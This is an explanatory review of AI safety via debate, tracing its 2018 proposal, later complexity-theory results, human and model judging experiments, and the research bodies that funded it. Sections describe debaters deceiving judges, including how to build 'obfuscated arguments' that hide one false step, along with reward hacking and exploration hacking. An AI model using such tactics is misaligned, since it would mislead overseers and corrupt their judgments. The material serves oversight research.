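# Geoffrey Irving's proposal for AI safety via debate: its influence and its critics

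## What Irving proposed and who took it up

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, who decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind, New York University (NYU), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since taken it up, nearly all with some changes.

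Debate is part of a wider field called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, in a way that keeps working once they reach and pass human performance.

### The problem

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do with them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a model can learn them by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can still recognise a good attempt. For these tasks, developers can use human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer.

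Human feedback becomes unreliable when a person can read an answer and still not know whether it is right. Julian Michael, who worked on debate at NYU, gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A reader who does not understand the science has no good way to grade such a report, so feedback rewards whatever looks right. A model trained for long enough against a weak grader learns to exploit the grader's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Irving illustrated this with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. A program trained against an opponent of fixed, modest strength picks up habits that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one.

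An obvious fix is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism needs a critic too, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this process, with two systems attacking each other's arguments until the person knows enough to decide. They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification, a related proposal by Christiano and others in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and an AI system answers those.

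### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win more often.

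Both debaters can be copies of a single model. This is self-play, the technique behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, and it ensures that each debater's opponent improves as fast as it does. To save human time, Irving and colleagues expected developers to train another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. After training, the user can take the model's answer from step 2 without holding a debate.

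The proposal's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate leaves out most considerations, such as beaches and temperatures, and follows only the line of argument that both debaters think will decide the question. A debater who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, has conceded. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. These rules keep debates short enough for a person to follow, even when the full set of arguments and counterarguments would be far too large to read.

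The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that could be true for some judges and questions and false for others. If it holds, a debater who lies against a competent opponent will usually lose. They therefore hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium in practice, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures, since developers might otherwise not use debate.

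The 2018 rules let both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues counted this as an advantage over courtroom argument and competitive debating, because no one is rewarded for defending an assigned falsehood. Several later groups dropped this feature.

### The pixel experiment

The paper supports the claim with a theorem about idealised judges and one small experiment. Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the judge, they trained a classifier to identify a digit from four or six of its non-zero pixels, chosen at random. Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Neither player could fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose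 misleading ones.

In one variant of the experiment, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge ended up with any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels, no debate | Honest player's wins, liar not committed | Honest player's wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
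| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the last column, which makes debate look somewhat better than it is. The judge chooses among ten digits when the pixels are random, but only between two when the liar is committed. This advantage is partly offset because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The middle column is the fairer comparison because the judge still chooses among all ten digits. There the gain from debate is 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Moving second also helped. In the uncommitted six-pixel game, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first.

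The experiment is thin evidence about debate between AI systems. The players were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximates what ideal players would do but does not test whether training would produce such players. The players could only reveal true pixels, whereas debaters using language can assert falsehoods, obscure a point or appeal to prejudice. A human judge also has beliefs and blind spots that a digit classifier lacks. The experiment had no condition in which a single player, honest or lying, chose all the pixels, so the results do not separate the value of having an opponent from the value of having a player pick informative pixels.

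Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs, arguing in ordinary language and revealing one pixel each. They reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but the sessions were informal, and they left proper tests to others.

### Who took it up

Irving's own team ran the first tests with people. At OpenAI he led the Reflection Team and hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems before a judge. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but then got stuck on obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Irving then moved to DeepMind to lead its Scalable Alignment Team, where the work became mathematical. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an impossibly large computation. In *Scalable AI Safety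 via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) changed the rules so that an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation.

Researchers at NYU and Anthropic made debate into something they could measure. No AI system yet exceeded people across the board, and if one did, nobody could tell whether a debate about its answers had reached the right result. To get around this, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used sandwiching, an idea from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and experts mark the results only at the end. The first trial used plain conversation with a chatbot instead of debate. Participants beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to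 36, which suggested that the design was workable.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about joint work at NYU and Anthropic, Samuel Bowman (2023) described a version of debate built for such tests. Bowman's slides list it as the group's primary agenda and credit Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic with formulating it. The judge faces a question with two possible answers, and each debater must defend an assigned answer. Judge and debaters talk freely instead of taking fixed turns. The debaters' reward depends on the confidence the judge reports, which may stay at 50-50 if neither side has made a complete case. The group took questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long stories that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. It also wrote a harder set, GPQA, which requires graduate-level knowledge of biology, physics or chemistry.

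Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and others first ran this design with people in every role, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They also added consultancy, the comparison that the pixel experiment lacked. In consultancy, an adviser talks to the judge without an opponent and has an even chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, having an opponent helps.

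This made progress measurable but limited what could be learned. Because one debater must always defend a falsehood, the experiments cannot show whether debaters free to choose would choose the truth, as the 2018 paper predicted. A judge's accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the original goal. Michael pointed out that the field's results up to 2024 showed supervisors becoming more accurate, while the aim is to train more accurate models. Bowman conceded that the NYU and Anthropic version fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, a case that Irving and colleagues had hoped to cover. Irving has since complained, in a forum comment, that most follow-up experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Even so, later research has built on the NYU work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper,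 builds on debate software that Samuel Arnesen wrote for the NYU project.

Google DeepMind kept working on debate after Irving left, and its latest work returns to training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person supplies the reward. Instead of two players defending rival answers, one player solves a mathematics problem, the other argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker AI model decides between them. The weaker judge represents a situation the researchers expect developers to face, in which an older model has to grade a newer one. They ask whether the judge's verdicts stay sound as training goes on and whether the model's own answers improve, which is closer to the question Irving's proposal raised in 2018 than judge accuracy alone.

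In April 2024, Irving joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. His reasons, given in *Why I joined AISI*, were that safety research was moving too slowly relative to AI and that too few people were doing technical work close to policy. The research agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published in May 2025 uses debate as a worked example of a broader method. The team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe. It then identifies the steps that nobody can yet support and gives them to complexity theorists, game theorists or cognitive scientists as separate problems. The team chose to establish honesty first, arguing that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception and that one can ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous. Michael doubts that honesty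 would prevent that much harm. A truthful system can still carry out a badly specified request, and people are often wrong about what they want, so no one can supply the right feedback.

Funding followed when AISI opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project* listing. Transformer reported the launch in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. The project's own page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The first round funded more than 60 projects across alignment research as a whole, so the total is a poor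 measure of support for debate in particular.

Other governments and academic theorists have joined the research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) was a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) involved specialists in learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from data. It had support from Canadian research funders, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

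Irving left AISI in 2026, for family reasons, and on 10 June announced a new nonprofit with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues launched it in *Sequent*, under that name. Two weeks later Irving renamed it Resolution in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, because a software verification start-up was already called Sequent. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, calls this its largest AI safety grant to date.

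Debate is now one of several approaches Irving is pursuing. Resolution also plans work on learning theory, on the stable personalities that models acquire in training, and on other topics, partly to address problems that debate leaves unsolved. The founders write in Resolution's launch post that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution.

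Four criticisms recur in this work, and the 2018 paper anticipated several of them. A debater can learn to win by exploiting judges' predictable mistakes. A dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that an honest opponent suspects an error but cannot find it. Training may fail, either because the debaters swing back and forth between honesty and deception or because a model avoids certain behaviour so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Finally, training may converge on a strategy that wins debates without being honest.

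## What the mathematics says about honest and dishonest debaters

Theorists study debate by replacing the human judge with a simple algorithm and asking which questions an honest debater can always win. The 2018 proposal's answer was very encouraging but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Since then, theorists have mostly tried to get the same result for debaters with realistic limits.

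### The 2018 theorem

The judge in the theorem is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. With only one debater, the judge could only decide problems whose answers come with a short proof it can check, a class called NP.

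Counting primes shows how the opponent helps the judge. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The rules make her split the count, so she claims 97 primes below 512 and 76 from 512 to 1,023. The second figure is one too high, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that range, and because her figures have to add up, at least one of the new figures must also be too high. Bob points to the error each time, and after ten halvings they reach a single number that Alice has wrongly counted as prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

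Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all numbers up to 2^300 takes 300 rounds. The debaters' job is much harder, because Bob needs the true count for each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^150 steps. The theorem assumes he has the count. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but not whether a debater with limited computing power can find the winning moves.

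### Obfuscated arguments

Debates between people showed how much this gap matters. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019 on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In early free-form debates, even smart and motivated judges could not reliably pick the right answer after about an hour.

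Dishonest debaters at first won by dodging questions. The researchers responded by making both sides break their arguments into short claims and argue about one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then worded their claims ambiguously and chose a meaning once they knew which one would help. The researchers then added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what came next, so a debater must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting the copy. In human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.

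Cross-examination helped with ambiguity but not with obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). For example, a dishonest debater might offer a false proof with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they reached the right answer by another route, but neither can tell which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the debate then turns to a single step, that step holds up 99 times out of 100 and the dishonest debater wins.

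A dishonest critic can make exactly the same complaint about a sound proof with 100 steps, that there is a mistake somewhere and each step has a 1% chance of containing it. The judge hears the same exchange whether the proof is sound or flawed. To tell which it is, someone has to check a large share of the steps, which is the work that debate was supposed to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. Splitting both assertions again, using new uncertain statements, gives four assertions, one of them false, and seven rounds in total give 128, still with only one false.

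As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were long too, so a judge could not identify the dishonest debater by length. Two honest arguments they wrote out for comparison had about 30 claims each with less than half of the structure filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. This is evidence that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not of how often those arguments would win. The post gives no tally of results, and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

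Cross-examination fails here because the liar can state all 100 steps clearly and answer every question about them consistently, while the honest debater doesn't know which step to ask about. In theory, cross-examination had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. But that result also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are answers with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and for a judge to check using random choices.

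### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the approach of having a debater write everything out, and worked out how cheap it could be. They called the result doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain it in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Some steps of the review need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The debate has three moves:

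1. Alice carries out the review and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say at each point of judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If the review takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps to win, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. The number of questions people must answer doesn't depend on the length of the review. An extended version handles human answers that vary from one occasion to the next. Alice predicts a probability, and if Bob disputes it, the judge repeats the question many times to check that her prediction is about right. The 2018 protocol for simulations could not deal with chance, because a liar could pick a series of outcomes that each looked plausible but were very unlikely together.

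The false 100-step proof fails under these rules if a person could judge each step, because Bob can check all 100. But Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A model may have reached its answer through shortcuts learned in training, and Brown-Cohen and Irving worry that the human-readable version of its argument could be as long as the training data. If Alice instead writes a short version and expands only the steps that Bob disputes, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

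Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. Bob would set her a similar problem to which he secretly knows the answer. This works for factoring, since Bob can choose two primes and multiply them. For some other problems, making up a question with a known answer is too hard.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

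1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares Bob's new probabilities with his old one. Alice gains if they disagree in the direction she named and loses if they disagree in the other direction. Bob's score is always the reverse of hers.
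5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it at higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities in the comparison.

In the earlier example of a false 100-step proof, Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She must instead pick a step and say how Bob's 99% is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is sound and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is not, so her average gain is zero. Like Bob, she cannot locate the flaw, so choosing a different step would not help.

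However, Bob can say the same about a sound proof. An honest Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob's 99% is off by only 0.01. She therefore gains only 0.01, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the verdict on the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. Suppose each of the 100 steps has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the whole proof holds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. But if exactly one step is wrong each time, and which one varies, the proof never holds. The definition has to cover this worst case, so ρ is 100.

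Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that a drug works because two thirds of the published studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. In software, Alice would need to supply enough overlapping tests that her case would still hold if any one of them were in doubt.

The theorem guarantees that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she earns at least a known minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn. This second guarantee does not need stability, so the protocol rejects true but unstable arguments rather than letting false ones through. Developers could therefore use Alice's average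 reward to check whether training had worked.

The June 2025 version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-wrote the corrected version from July 2026.

The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims he considers at once. This factor is about 33,000 with five subclaims and about 10^90 with 100, so Alice has to break each claim into only a few parts. She could repeatedly halve the 100-step proof, but each division can double the effect of a small error, and the seven divisions needed to reach single steps can multiply that effect by 128.

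### Disputes over the conditions

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Commenting on the protocol's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she said the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. A protocol can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but they had wanted a way to accept the honest ones. Irving agreed with her broader assessment. The announcement says the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

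Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a claim with enough independent pieces of evidence always has a stable argument, which works through a kind of majority vote. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But evidence that looks independent often comes from a single source, and UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, says this is hard to detect.

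UK AISI also concedes in the list that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a question before gathering evidence on it, and a wrong interpretation ruins everything that follows. UK AISI hopes to show that accidental mistakes at such points do less harm than deliberate ones, which would allow a weaker condition, but it lists this as a problem to solve.

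Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both players can use the same heuristics, as they could if they were copies of one model. He accepts that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, or a very different kind of model, she could make arguments Bob cannot answer. Irving thinks similar models can meet the condition if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context. Self-play alone is not enough, because the theorem requires the players to have equal knowledge of the question, and copies of one model may not.

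*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful. It proposes using a single prover instead.

### Human judgement as a black box

An obstacle facing single-prover methods led Irving and his AISI colleague Simon Marshall to argue that a useful result about any such protocol must relativise, meaning that it must still hold when some steps of a computation are answers from a black box. A human judge is a black box in this sense, because we can ask a person whether a study is flawed but cannot write down their judgement as a formula.

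In classical complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns the question into algebra and has the judge evaluate it at points that do not correspond to any yes-or-no question. A person cannot judge a study at such a point, so the method fails when the answer depends on human judgment. The 2018 debate theorem still holds in that case, meaning it relativises, because it needs only two opponents taking turns. Relativising is a minimum standard, though, and the theorem still fails for debaters with limited computing power.

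In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) work within this black-box model and find its limit. In their protocol, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

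| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the studies support the claim, and the majority decides | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim, and the majority decides | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof must hold | 100 | 1 in 100 |

If the argument has d levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of following the lie through every level is at least 1 in ρ^d, so the players repeat the debate about ρ^d times. The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. On every individual question, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions.

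Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Under any such protocol, finding the flaw takes a number of checks proportional to ρ^d, so the players must check a large share of the steps in the 100-step proof. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate shares. Irving and Marshall allowed for this possibility when they called their requirement a rule of thumb. A better protocol would have to use something specific about how people judge.

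### Reading a debate and learning from one

The judge's workload is a smaller obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate transcript a judge has to read. Suppose Alice performs a calculation with about a million elementary operations and writes down the result of each. Bob names one operation that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, and the three one-bit values needed to check that operation, for a total of 23 bits. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't establish whether a real debater in Bob's position could find the error.

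*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that earlier proofs about debate assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. Those proofs establish that a winning honest strategy exists, but in training a model has to discover that strategy from the judge's verdicts. The paper also argues that AI systems will probably surpass people more in what they have learned about the world than in raw computing power.

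The paper models debate as a series of questions. The debaters get a verdict on each one but never see the true answer. The paper describes cases where debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These constructed examples show that competition can be the wrong way to learn, but not how often it is.

Judges' errors also do more damage in this model than wrong labels do in standard online learning, where k wrong labels lead to about k extra mistakes, plus a term that matters less as k grows. The paper constructs debate problems where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d can be arbitrarily large. On such problems, a judge who rarely errs could still train a model that is often wrong.

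## Experiments in which people and models judge debates

Mathematical work on debate takes the judge's answers as given, so it doesn't show whether real people judge well enough. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that only experiments could settle that question. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers with debaters than alone, while a judge who likes hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. Their intuition was that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

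Language models could not yet sustain a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. The experimenters have to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The debaters also have to be skilled, because if nobody has practised lying, honest debaters may win for that reason alone, and the result reveals little about a trained AI system. Irving and Askell had tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one, a lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge sided with the liar. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate, and researchers at NYU later did the same.

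### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In the first larger experiments, debaters could read a text that the judge could not. This information gap stands in for the difference in ability between a future AI system and a person. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested this setup with human debaters and judges on questions from the QuALITY reading test. They allowed one turn of argument in one experiment and two in another. Neither significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

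In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues gave judges a larger part by letting them question the debaters and decide when to stop. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from NYU's debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

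A judge who gave the right answer a probability p and ended the debate after t extra rounds scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. With no extra rounds, giving the right answer 90% scored about −0.15, staying at 50% scored −1, and giving the wrong answer 90% scored about −3.3. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed, and by continuing only when they expected to learn enough from another round to outweigh the 0.05 penalty.

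The researchers compared debate with consultancy, which has a single adviser. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a model learns to say false things because people cannot tell they are false. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges saw equal amounts of text in both conditions.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. The pattern of mistakes also favoured debate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do better. But when the researchers replaced the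 human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, they found no difference between the two methods. Their comparison was imperfectly controlled, because they added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates.

Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They also hid QuALITY stories from the judges, who were either people or weaker language models. Model judges reached 76% accuracy after reading debates, compared with 48% when they answered without help or the story. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

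Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate. Debate training rewards persuasion, not truth, so if more persuasive debaters had misled judges more often, training would have made judges less accurate. The researchers improved the debaters without using correct answers, as developers would have to do for questions nobody can answer.

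### Debates in which the judge sees everything

In these experiments, an opposing debater can help the judge just by quoting the right passage. Oversight is harder when the judge has all the information and still cannot tell whether an answer is right. Khan and colleagues ran a few tests of this kind, using the same model as judge and debater, and found that debate did no better than asking the judge directly.

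Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this case on a large scale in 2024. They used nine sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, three of which came with an article hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets. On the three sets with a hidden article, they also did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but worse than when they could read the article. On the other six, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

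Beating consultancy is also a weak test, since the consultant has to argue for a falsehood half the time. The researchers therefore ran versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose which answer to defend. A consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, and right choices only slightly more often. This is better evidence for debate than the accuracy figures, because a model in training would mostly defend answers it had chosen itself. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the AI judges may have underperformed because developers tune models to answer questions directly and not to weigh arguments.

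*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more specific account of when an opponent helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one that had no critic. They scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything.

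| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

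In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking with a critic than without one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Developers could still test both conditions in advance, as recommended in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same experiments.

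Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The 2018 proposal relied on debaters following a disagreement down to a point the judge could check, but these debates helped judges without that process. Rebuttals might still matter during training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

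The largest recent study of human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges picked a statement before and after reading the debate, so the researchers could see how it changed their minds. The AI judges in the table below were not told what to believe beforehand.

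| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

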